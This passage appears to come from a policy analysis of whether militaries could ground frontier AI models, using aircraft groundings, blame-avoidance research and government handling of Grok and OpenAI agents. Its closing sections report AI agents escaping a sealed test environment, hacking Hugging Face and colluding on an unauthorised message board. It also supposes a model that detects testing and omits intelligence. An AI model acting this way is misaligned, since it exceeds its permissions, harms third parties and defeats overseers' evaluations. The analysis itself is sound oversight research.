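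Allies also have fewer alternatives. France can turn to Mistral, a Paris developer that has an agreement with the French armed forces, but most allies have no domestic company close to the frontier. If they rejected American models because their alignment is unverified, they would have to use weaker models with the same problem or work without AI models.

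## Do militaries ground aircraft they suspect are unsafe?

Militaries often ground a whole fleet on suspicion, sometimes before anyone knows what is wrong. In 2011 the US Air Force stopped flying its F-22 fighters for four months because pilots had symptoms it couldn't explain, then resumed flying without finding the cause. This is the nearest precedent for suspending an AI model that nobody has shown to be faulty. But the F-22 pilots could feel the problem, whereas a user of a misaligned model might not notice anything.

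### Who can ground an aircraft

Several authorities can stop a US military aircraft from flying. According to Rosenberg's *NAVAIR clears V-22s for return to flight following proprotor gearbox inspections*, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) decides whether the V-22 Osprey is safe to fly for every service that uses it. It does this through a flight clearance, which also sets the limits within which crews may fly. The command that operates an aircraft or the one that maintains it can also ground it. Under the F-22's safety protocol, a single unit could pause its own flights.

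A military doesn't have to prove that an aircraft is defective before grounding it. In May 2026 a T-38 training jet crashed in Alabama after both pilots ejected, and the Air Force paused the whole fleet while the cause was still unknown. Military Times' *T-38 Talon flight operations halted fleetwide amid crash investigation* (2026) reports that engineers would work out what to look for, and each jet could fly again once it had passed an inspection and had any necessary repairs. Crews would train in simulators in the meantime.

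| Aircraft and start of grounding | Fleet | Trigger | Length | Exceptions and limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-22, May 2011 | Fewer than 190 | Unexplained symptoms in pilots | Four months | Restrictions after flights resumed |
| F-35A, 29 July 2022 | Several hundred | Suspect part in ejection seats | While crews inspected the seats | Covered one Air Force command |
| CH-47, August 2022 | About 400 | Engine fires | Until repairs; no date given | None announced |
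| V-22, 6 December 2023 | More than 400 | Crash that killed eight | Three months | Emergency flights by one Marine unit |

### The F-22's oxygen problem

Between April 2008 and May 2011, F-22 pilots reported 14 incidents with symptoms resembling oxygen shortage. Gregory Martin, a retired general who led the Air Force's scientific review, said investigators found no root cause for ten of them (DVIDS, 2012). In one case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Return*, a pilot clipped a tree while landing in Alaska and later couldn't remember it.

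According to the record of a 2012 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the head of Air Combat Command first limited the F-22 to 25,000 feet, where a pilot who loses oxygen has more time to react. Reports of symptoms kept increasing, and the Air Force grounded the fleet in May 2011.

Flights resumed that September. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, said "We do not have a smoking gun here," but he thought recent studies had given enough insight to make a return "prudent and appropriate". The conditions, listed by the 33rd Fighter Wing, required crews to inspect every aircraft's life-support system and then check it daily. They also required pilots to wear extra protective equipment and take baseline medical tests, so that doctors could recognise later changes. Instructors and flight leaders flew first.

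Martin's board finished its work in January 2012 without finding a cause, though it had narrowed the problem to either the amount or the quality of the pilots' oxygen. Airforce Technology's *USAF SAB fails to determine physiological events related to F-22 Raptor* quotes Martin defending the F-22's return to flight on the grounds that safety measures could reduce the risk even though nobody had found its source. The Air Force later concluded that pilots had been getting too little oxygen, and normal operations resumed in April 2013, about 18 months after the grounding ended.

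This approach depended on pilots noticing if the problem came back. Fourteen incidents in about 37 months is roughly one every 2.6 months. If the new measures had done nothing and pilots flew as much as before, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of four months without an incident. The chance of eight months without one would have been about 5 per cent, so going that long would have been fairly good evidence that the measures were working.

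The Air Force didn't have to wait that long for evidence. Soon after the F-22s returned to flight, a pilot from the 1st Fighter Wing in Virginia reported losing oxygen in the air, and the wing stopped flying them again, according to Flight Journal. An analyst has no physical symptoms to warn them that a model has left something out of a summary, so eight months without a reported problem would be little evidence of whether the model was sound.

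### The V-22 Osprey

An Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan on 29 November 2023, killing all eight people on board. Early evidence suggested that a part had failed, and NAVAIR grounded the fleet on 6 December. When it lifted the grounding on 8 March 2024, an official claimed "high confidence" about which component had failed and how (Rosenberg 2024).

The Ospreys returned to flight without new parts. Colonel Brian Taylor, the programme manager, said the Osprey was "essentially the same aircraft that was flying on December 5th", according to Task & Purpose's *Osprey back in the air, but with no new parts or fix*. NAVAIR had instead changed inspection intervals, maintenance rules and operating limits. Breaking Defense reports that one limit restricted how far crews could fly from a safe landing place.

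NAVAIR suspended flights again in December 2024, this time for 14 days. Crews had to check how many hours each aircraft's gearboxes had flown. Aircraft with gearboxes above a secret threshold could fly under the March rules, while those with newer gearboxes needed extra precautions (NAVAIR, 2024). Older gearboxes were presumably considered safer because a flaw in the metal would probably have shown up already.

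Official reviews in December 2025 found that the grounding had left many of the Osprey's problems unresolved. Diana Moldafsky of GAO summarised the agency's findings in testimony to Congress (Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*). The programme office had 79 risk assessments dating back to 2010, and 34 were still open or under observation. The median age of these unresolved assessments was about nine years, excluding six for general hazards such as bird strikes. The Air Force's rate of serious Osprey accidents had risen from about 51 per 100,000 flight hours in 2015–2022 to about 89 in 2023 and 2024.

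NAVAIR's review found that the Osprey's overall risk had been growing since it entered service. The Cipher Brief's *New Reports Reveal Years of Unaddressed Osprey Safety Risks* reports that the gearbox's manufacturing flaw dated from 2006, but the programme office did not formally assess the risk until March 2024, the month flights resumed. The Navy expects to complete the fixes in 2033 or 2034. The Marine Corps is already installing gearbox parts made of harder steel and calls the Osprey "a safe and reliable aircraft" (Nieberg 2026, *Marine Corps says Ospreys are getting a safety-focused overhaul*).

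The Marines have good reason to keep flying the Osprey. It provides 75 per cent of the assault lift from their helicopters and tiltrotors, according to ExecutiveGov's *Marine Corps Completes MV-22B Osprey Program of Record*. Their aviation chief said that "Marine commanders build operations around the assumption that the MV-22B will be there." In August 2022, the Air Force grounded its Ospreys over a clutch problem, but the Marines kept flying theirs and said their pilots could compensate. Although the military depended on the Osprey, all three services grounded it after a fatal crash.

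### Groundings without a death

The F-35A and CH-47 cases show that militaries sometimes ground aircraft without a death. In April 2022 a routine inspection at a base in Utah found a problem with the explosive cartridges in the F-35A's ejection seat, according to Rich (2022). Air Combat Command let pilots keep flying for three months before it began a 90-day inspection of its jets on 19 July. It grounded them ten days later to speed up the inspection, when no seat was known to have failed in an emergency.

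A military can sometimes ground only part of a fleet. In December 2022 the Pentagon grounded a small group of F-35s after one crashed in Texas, possibly because a fuel tube failed (Losey, 2022, *Pentagon grounds some F-35s after ejection on Texas runway*).

The Army acted more broadly in August 2022, when it grounded all of its roughly 400 CH-47 Chinook transport helicopters after fuel leaks caused a small number of engine fires. No one was hurt. Casiano (2022), in *Army grounds entire fleet of Chinook helicopters over engine fires*, reported that officials were looking at just over 70 aircraft with a suspect part. The Army already knew what caused the leaks. Honeywell, the engine maker, blamed faulty seals made by another company, according to Military Times' *Army grounds entire CH-47 Chinook helicopter fleet over engine fires* (2022). The Army gave no end date for the grounding, but it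 knew which repairs would end it.

### The Patriot missile system in 2003

The Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, stayed in service after killing friendly aircrew. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot tracked an American F-16, and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar. A British report on the Tornado, quoted by The Register (2004), attributed the shootdown to a failure to identify the aircraft as friendly, and described the Patriot's American crew as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

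The Army kept using the Patriot while changing its hardware, software and operating procedures. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the system between August 2003 and June 2004. The panel called the Patriot's performance a "substantial success", and the system appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The panel also found that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". It was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

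Switching off the Patriot would have left troops exposed to missiles, which probably explains why the Army changed how crews used it instead. A faulty aircraft also endangers its own crew, who will complain about it, whereas the Patriot's operators were safe from its errors. A frontier model that helps analysts or targeteers is more like the Patriot, because its users may feel exposed without it and other people bear most of the harm if it is wrong.

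### Whether the conditions for grounding hold for a model

Officials ground aircraft most easily when they have a visible warning, a fleet they can identify, someone with authority to act, another way to do the work, and a test for whether the aircraft can safely return to service. Only some of these conditions apply to frontier models.

Unverified alignment gives no visible warning. All the aircraft cases began with a crash, a fire, a symptom or a suspect part, and for the Osprey the military could also compare the latest accident rate with earlier years. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for intelligence summaries, such as serious omissions per 100,000. An agency could estimate one by regularly checking a random sample, and it could respond to a worrying result as the Air Force responded to the F-35A's suspect cartridges. But it would then be acting on evidence about one model, and unverified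 alignment alone would still not prompt it to act.

An agency can identify the copies of a model on its own networks, since each runs on an approved system. To find copies inside contractors' software, it would need an inventory of which products use which version. Even then, it couldn't clear copies one at a time, as the Army could clear a Chinook after finding its seals sound, because copies of the same version share the same flaws. Officials could still restrict the model by use, for example by suspending intelligence summaries while letting staff draft memos with it.

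The authority to suspend a model partly exists. The official who grants a system's authority to operate can revoke it, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal. But neither role was designed to judge whether a model has the wrong goals. The Pentagon could give one official the power to suspend a named version on every network for, say, 30 days on reasonable suspicion. That official would have technical staff who don't work for the office that uses the model, and a senior commander could authorise exceptions in an emergency. President Trump's order to adopt frontier models "without delay" would make this power harder to use unless the rules said that a suspension took precedence.

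Such an official would not be enough alone. NAVAIR had power over the Osprey's flight clearance, yet known risks went unresolved for years. An official responsible for AI models would also need deadlines for dealing with reported problems, and some protection from blame for acting on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong.

An agency that has doubts about only one model could move its work to a rival model it had already approved, just as the Navy used the older C-2A Greyhound to supply an aircraft carrier during the Osprey grounding. If the agency has doubts about every frontier model, the only substitute is people, who could practise working without the models, much as T-38 crews used simulators.

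A test for whether a model can safely return to service is the hardest condition to create. Inspectors knew what to look for in the Chinook's seals and the F-35A's cartridges. The F-22 returned to service without an explanation for its problem, and an agency could likewise bring back a model under restrictions without having verified its alignment. Limiting the model's access and having analysts check samples of its work would reduce the possible harm, but it wouldn't give officials the kind of evidence about the original problem that the F-22's pilots could provide.

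### Short groundings and wartime exceptions

The F-22 and V-22 returned to flight within about four months of being grounded, although restrictions on both lasted much longer. Sceptics can object that groundings are too brief, and too rare in wartime, to be much of a precedent. A pause of a few months wouldn't verify a model's alignment, but it could give officials time to investigate a specific warning and decide which uses to restrict.

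War makes officials more reluctant to ground aircraft. On 12 August 2026, an Apache attack helicopter crashed in Texas, killing two soldiers. Two days later, the Army stopped Apache training flights until it had "a better understanding" of the cause, according to ABC11's *Army temporarily grounds all Apache helicopter flights after fatal crash* (2026). But the Army did not mention stopping the Apache's combat missions in the Iran war, as Boston 25 News' *Army temporarily halts Apache helicopter training missions after Texas crash* noted. By 17 August, the training pause was due to end that week, according to a memo (Novelly, 2026, *Army's Apache grounding prompted by deadly Texas crash will end this week*).

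The earlier cases fit the same pattern. The United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Libya during the F-22 grounding, but it wasn't using the F-22 in either. The Osprey grounding did cover Marines deployed near the Israel–Hamas war, who were on standby for a possible evacuation from Lebanon, but they could fly their Ospreys in an emergency if a three-star commander approved, according to USNI News' *Marines in Med, Red Sea Can Fly MV-22s in Emergency* (2023). The Pentagon allowed similar exceptions when it ordered units to remove Claude.

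An emergency exception makes more sense for an aircraft than for a model that might be misaligned. A weak gearbox is no more likely to fail during an evacuation than on a training flight, but a misaligned model might behave well in routine work and misbehave only when the stakes are high. An agency that suspended the model for everything except wartime operations could be keeping it in the work where it is most dangerous.

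## Who is blamed for withdrawing a security system, and who for keeping it?

If something goes wrong, an official who withdrew a model can expect more blame than one who kept it. Officials may therefore keep a suspect model even when withdrawing it would be better for the country. Suppose an agency stops using the model that summarises its intercepted messages, and a month later its analysts miss a warning of an attack. Investigators will find a signed, dated order to withdraw the model. They could also run the old model on the same messages and show that it would have picked out the warning.

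Suppose the agency keeps the model, and the model leaves the warning out of its summary. Investigators may never connect the attack with the summary. If they do, they will find that a developer trained the model, a contractor built it into a larger system, one official approved it, another told staff to use it, and an analyst trusted it. Running the model again may prove little, because it could detect that it is being tested and summarise the message correctly.

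The prediction that agencies will keep such models depends on three conditions. People must be able to see a failure after withdrawal and trace it to a decision. The harm from keeping a model must be uncertain, delayed and spread across many people. And officials must care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit.

### Evidence that officials avoid blame

Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding scapegoats or passing decisions to others. Some give up discretion that could have earned them credit.

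Most of the people who would decide whether to keep or withdraw a model don't stand for election, but they still have reputations to protect. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) cite studies in which officeholders try to protect theirs and to gain power within their institutions. Hood's *The Blame Game* describes organisations whose procedures seem to ensure that nobody is responsible for anything.

*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) used two school exam scandals to explore the idea that officeholders retreat in stages, first denying that there is a problem and later denying that it is their fault. If a model omitted intelligence, an official could deny for a long time that there was a problem, because critics would first have to find an omission.

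Defensive decisions, in which managers protect themselves instead of choosing what is best for the organisation, seem to be common in public offices. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of the ten were at least partly defensive, and 80 per cent admitted to at least one. The paper identified the habit of looking for someone to blame after a failure as a major cause, although a survey can't establish this as firmly as an experiment.

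A defensive decision isn't always cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investment managers before the 2008 financial crisis who followed everyone else in buying assets they thought were overvalued. An official who keeps a doubtful model because every other office uses it is protected from blame in the same way.

Other research is less favourable to Weaver. *Risky business?* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) found that voters in Britain and Denmark rewarded governments for expanding welfare about as much as they punished them for cutting it. *Are public managers more risk averse?* reports experiments in which public managers were no more averse to risk or attached to the status quo than private managers. This doesn't contradict the German survey, since private managers may also make many defensive decisions.

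Studies also disagree about how much voters value prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although the paper estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of a 2022 study, disputes this and adds that legislators typically underestimate voters' support for preparedness. An official who expects voters to be angry may avoid withdrawing a security system as a precaution, even if voters would forgive it.

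### The decision in numbers

Suppose that keeping a model carries an expected harm to the country of 20 units, and withdrawing it an expected harm of 12 (all figures here are illustrative). Withdrawing it is better for the country by 8 units. But suppose the official in charge would bear 20 per cent of the blame for harm from keeping the model and 80 per cent of the blame for harm from withdrawing it. The official's expected blame is 0.2 × 20 = 4 for keeping the model and 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 for withdrawing it, so an official who wants to minimise blame will keep it.

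More generally, let *k* be the official's share of the blame for keeping the model and *w* the share for withdrawing it. An official who thinks only about blame keeps the model if *w* × 12 is greater than *k* × 20, or equivalently if *w*/*k* is greater than 20/12, about 1.67. In the example the ratio is 4, so the official would keep the model unless the expected harm from keeping it exceeded 48.

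The 20 per cent share can reflect both the chance that anyone discovers the harm and how much of the blame the official would then take. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent and the official would take 40 per cent of the blame, the expected share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. It is lower still for an official who expects to have left the job before the harm is discovered.

Real officials also care about the country. Suppose the official here counts each unit of national harm as a fraction *c* of a unit of personal harm. The total harm they weigh is 4 + 20*c* if they keep the model and 9.6 + 12*c* if they withdraw it, so withdrawal becomes the better choice when *c* is above 0.7. An official would therefore withdraw the model despite the blame only if they cared strongly about the public.

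### Mission criticality

Officials can defend keeping a system by calling it mission-critical, the test the Pentagon used for exemptions when it removed Claude. The label is a good reason to expect withdrawal to do harm, but a misaligned model can also do more damage in critical work. If the work in the example is twice as important, the harm from keeping the model doubles to 40 and the harm from withdrawing it doubles to 24, so withdrawal is still better for the country. The official's personal losses also double, to 8 for keeping the model and 19.2 for withdrawing it, so the personal advantage of keeping it grows from 5.6 to 11.2.

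A model's importance to a mission is a reason to keep it only if that importance increases the harm from withdrawing the model more than it increases the harm the model could do if misaligned. This may be true of a model that helps defend a base under attack, where any gap in the defence gets people killed immediately and people can see most of the model's mistakes. It is less likely to be true of a model that summarises intelligence. Importance to a mission is also a better reason to postpone a withdrawal until a substitute is ready than to rule one out.

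### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Pentagon policy probably makes withdrawing a system riskier for the official who orders it. In an AI strategy memorandum to senior leaders on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth didn't define alignment. In the AI researcher's sense, the Pentagon would be accepting some misalignment for the sake of speed. Managers also use the word for agreement between offices or policies, which would mean that the Pentagon shouldn't wait for every office to agree. The managers' sense fits the text slightly better. The surrounding paragraph is about cycle times and adoption rates and doesn't mention how models behave. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" only in the managers'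 sense, as when he wants existing AI guidance to match his directives. On either reading, someone who delays a model over doubts about its goals is working against the strategy.

In the memorandum, Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast its seven leading AI projects, which include GenAI.mil, deploy their systems, and to report the results to his deputy every month. The office must also measure how much staff use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. Decisions about which capabilities to fund and which to retire will be based mainly on those figures.

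If an office withdraws a model, the office's usage falls in the next report, but no listed measure records any harm the withdrawal prevented. A good measure of mission impact might show that a model was unreliable, but it would probably not detect that the model had left out something nobody knew existed. Officials already present usage as an achievement. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported their claim in June, when adoption was still below 50 per cent.

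Hegseth also ordered a funding review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. A commander who wants troops to practise working without a model, so that its later withdrawal would do less harm, might therefore have to defend the exercise's budget.

Three days after the memorandum, Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers in test and evaluation and in authority to operate "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A tester who asks for another month can normally say that caution protects soldiers, but after the speech, colleagues could accuse that tester of endangering soldiers. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any testing requirement that isn't in a statute.

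Hegseth also defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that staff use securely and lawfully. This definition would rule out a model if someone could show that it misled its users.

### When keeping the model is the bigger risk

An official's incentives can reverse after a disaster. Zeelenberg, van den Bos, van Dijk and Pieters (2002) ran four experiments on how people judge decisions. Participants thought someone who acted would feel more regret than someone who did nothing if earlier results had been good or they knew of none, but less regret if an earlier result had been bad. Regret isn't the same as blame, but the finding is consistent with militaries grounding aircraft after a crash. An official who kept a model after it had publicly sabotaged an operation would probably find that decision hard to defend.

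A disaster may need to affect an agency's own work before anyone is blamed for keeping the system. *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Hegseth confirmed in January that Grok would join the Pentagon's systems, despite a global backlash over sexualised images that users had made with it, including images of children. In August, after several incidents with AI models, lawmakers did criticise the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Critics have no such incident to point to when a model's alignment is merely unverified.

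Blame for keeping a dangerous system is also easier to assign if one authority has the job of stopping it. When reviewers found old, unresolved risks in the Osprey, they could ask what Naval Air Systems Command had done about them. The Pentagon has no clear equivalent for AI models. War on the Rocks points out that President Trump's June memorandum named no office to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable. According to GAO, the cuts to the operational test office eliminated its senior deputy directors and many of the staff who assessed particular weapons.

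The Pentagon's council on responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter when GAO reported in October 2026, according to Military Times. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan. Representative Don Bacon complained at a 2025 hearing that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

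Even officials who know of a risk may not have broken any rule by going ahead. The radio station KJZZ reports that in GAO's survey of ten military AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, but those principles come from a memo that isn't a binding instruction.

Officials can also blame the developer. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). This division of work is sensible because developers can change a model's training and agencies usually can't.

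A leader can earn credit for withdrawing a system. Trump and Hegseth presented the break with Anthropic as a defence of the military's authority. The order also protected their subordinates from blame, since a commander who lost a useful tool could say that the president had made the decision. But Trump and Hegseth could accuse a company of defying them. A leader who withdrew every frontier model because nobody could verify that they were aligned would have no company to accuse, and would have to explain the loss to the troops who used the models.

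Leaders may also overestimate how much they gain by shifting blame. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that executives who accepted blame after a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. They would still have done better to avoid the crisis, so the finding should only partly reassure an official about ordering a withdrawal.

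### The case for speed

Defenders of the Pentagon's approach can argue that officials keep models because they need them. Hegseth called the current threat "a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences", according to DefenseScoop. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026, the senator who introduced the witnesses warned that China was rapidly closing the gap in AI.

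These speakers don't show how much harm any particular delay would cause, but delays do cause harm. If a model would help defenders find a missile launcher an hour earlier, people may die because it arrives late. War on the Rocks criticises the Pentagon's weak testing but says that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago, and that getting a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months.

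In the worked example, a war might raise the expected harm of withdrawal from 12 to 25. Keeping the model, with an expected harm of 20, would then be better for the country. An official who cared only about blame and one who cared only about the country would both keep it, so outsiders can't infer cowardice from the decision alone. They would learn more from the official's records, which might show whether anyone had estimated the harm from keeping the model.

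War on the Rocks also disputes that testing and speed always conflict. Soldiers stop trusting a model if nobody has worked out how it fails, and may then avoid using it. Testing that a commander trusts could therefore speed up adoption.

### Changing the blame ratio

An agency could change how its officials share the blame, or reduce the harm withdrawal would cause. The table applies some possible changes to the example, again with invented figures.

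| Arrangement | Personal cost of keeping | Personal cost of withdrawing | Official's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 | Keep |
| Audits make any harm certain to come to light | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 | Keep |
| The same audits, and one named official answers for keeping the model | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 | Withdraw |
| A rule agreed in advance triggers the withdrawal | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 | Withdraw |
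| A rehearsed fallback cuts the harm of withdrawal to 4 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | Withdraw |

Audits alone don't change the official's choice in this example, because many other people still share the blame for what the auditors find. An agency could make one person answerable for keeping a model by requiring that person to sign a decision every six months that states the known risks and the reasons for accepting them. The Pentagon already wants a "single accountable leader" for each of its seven leading AI projects, though under its strategy it judges them mainly on speed and results. The Pentagon could also make these leaders answer for harm.

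A rule agreed in advance relies on the willingness to give up discretion that Weaver described. An agency might decide to suspend a model automatically if analysts find two serious omissions in a random sample of 300 summaries. The official who carries out the suspension is following a rule that colleagues accepted before anyone knew the result. The same rule could also protect an official who keeps a dangerous model, because the official can easily defend the decision by saying the model passed, even if the test was poor.

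Rehearsals can make withdrawal less harmful. The modular systems that the strategy calls for can also help if another model is acceptable, because the Pentagon can replace their parts quickly.

Managers can also make it safer to admit doubts. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organisation a hypothetical decision. They made more defensive choices when the scenario had both a team where it was unsafe to speak up and a leader who wasn't authentic. Either a safe team or an authentic leader was enough to prevent the increase. The experiment didn't involve a military organisation, where subordinates may have much more to fear from a superior.

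An agency can also overcorrect. Suppose the true harms are reversed, with 12 for keeping the model and 20 for withdrawing it, and the official bears 70 per cent of the blame for keeping it and 30 per cent for withdrawing it. The official then faces blame of 8.4 for keeping the model and 6 for withdrawing it, and so withdraws it even though the country would be better off keeping it. If the two shares of blame are equal, an official who thinks only about blame chooses the option with the lower expected harm in both cases, provided that the estimates of harm are right.

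## What have governments done when models they use misbehaved?

When models have misbehaved, governments have mostly investigated, repaired their own computer systems or declined to adopt the models. No government is publicly known to have withdrawn a model from security work because it doubted the model's alignment. The best-documented episodes involve xAI's Grok and OpenAI's agents, and the Pentagon kept adopting both companies' products.

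### Grok

In July 2025 xAI updated Grok, and the chatbot began posting racist and antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". A week later the Pentagon announced its award to xAI. A defence representative told Mathews that the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other winners (*Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, 2025).

Officials had presumably chosen xAI before the posts appeared, since a week is very little time to arrange a contract. They could still have postponed the announcement. Other federal bodies were more hesitant about Grok, and some changed their position:

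| Date | Body | Decision on Grok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under President Biden | Pentagon's AI office | Declined to pursue any use |
| November 2024 | NSA | Found security concerns that other models didn't raise |
| July 2025 | Pentagon's AI office | Signed the agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Summer 2025 | General Services Administration (GSA) | Dropped Grok from a planned offer to agencies |
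| September 2025 | GSA | Signed a new deal at 42 cents |
| February 2026 | GSA | Still kept Grok off its own AI testing site |
| February 2026 | Pentagon | Agreed to use Grok on classified systems |
| August 2026 | Pentagon | Added Grok to GenAI.mil |

The GSA came closest to rejecting Grok over its behaviour. WIRED reported that the agency was about to announce a partnership with xAI when staff were told to remove Grok from the offer. Two employees thought Grok's antisemitic posts were the reason, but the official reason is unclear, according to Futurism. The GSA told FedScoop that it was treating all companies equally and that the timing of approvals depended on its evaluation standards and each provider's readiness.

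If the two employees were right, the posts kept Grok out for less than three months. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents and gave them a way to upgrade to versions meeting federal and Pentagon security standards. The price was good for 18 months, the longest term the GSA had yet offered in its discounted AI deals, FedScoop reported.

GSA staff remained wary of Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that officials had told them to put xAI's logo on USAi, a site where federal employees can try different models. The logo was added, but the site did not offer Grok, largely because of safety concerns. An internal GSA report said Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". A senior GSA official replied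 that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on its purchasing schedule.

The Pentagon had also received warnings about Grok. According to The Wall Street Journal, the NSA's classified review deterred some parts of the department from using it. The Pentagon's AI office had earlier objected that Grok's training data was hard to trace and that xAI hadn't done enough to attack its own model and fix the weaknesses. Later testing suggested that Grok was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning.

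Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it was aligned with the government's ethics and standards. Johnson resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. In public he said only that he was proud of his team.

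The Pentagon had some grounds for going ahead. xAI had released newer models since the NSA's review, so the findings of November 2024 may have been out of date. Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. An agency can use a model this way without trusting it with anything important. But the Pentagon's plans went well beyond war games. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to put leading models on "every unclassified and classified network" (WYSU, 2026).

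He made it during the backlash over sexualised images that users had created with Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's online-safety regulator opened an investigation. These measures were meant to protect the public, and neither Malaysia nor Indonesia is known to have used Grok for security work.

The Wall Street Journal published its report on 27 February, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon was replacing Claude with Grok, even though the NSA's reviewers had found problems in Grok that they had not found in Claude. xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" term and Anthropic had not. In this case, the contract terms mattered more to the Pentagon than the NSA's findings.

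On 15 March Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA, the GSA and Johnson had identified. She noted that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google search results in 2025. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* describes a letter from more than 30 organisations that urged the White House budget office to bar Grok from federal use. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an answer to Warren, and Grok remained available.

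Some agencies may have quietly restricted Grok without withdrawing it. *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, from the news-summary site Particle.news, claims that several had reduced their everyday use of it, but this is unconfirmed. It also says that the GSA's administrator took his concerns to the White House, whose chief of staff then called xAI. The company reportedly replied that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes.

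In late February a Pentagon spokesman expected Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future", but it arrived six months later. ChatGPT took about as long and arrived on the same day, so the delay probably came from something that affected both products, such as security accreditation, rather than from safety concerns about Grok.

The GSA's reviewers worried that Grok was too obedient. A model that helps anyone with anything could be dangerous on a classified network because an intruder could easily direct it, but it isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The evidence against Grok was therefore mostly evidence of weak safeguards. Although that evidence was much more specific than the general doubt about every frontier model, it didn't keep Grok out of the Pentagon.

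### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI gave governments clearer evidence of models acting against their developer's intentions. It reported that, while it was testing its agents' hacking skills, one agent had broken out of the sealed test environment, obtained internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (summarised by Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm).

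On 26 August OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR, which evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

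Five days later the Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil. One official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI appears to have named the model that ChatGPT Mil runs on, so outsiders can't tell whether it was the one that attacked Hugging Face. ChatGPT Mil might have launched with an older model, a closely related one or the same model with different safeguards. Officials would have needed to know which to decide whether the attack was relevant.

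The launch wasn't necessarily reckless. ChatGPT Mil began as a tool for unclassified documents, with chat, files, projects and custom chatbots, and the Pentagon said more features would follow. A chatbot that drafts a travel form has far fewer chances to do harm than hundreds of agents in a hacking test. The product had also passed its security tests, though these mostly concerned data.

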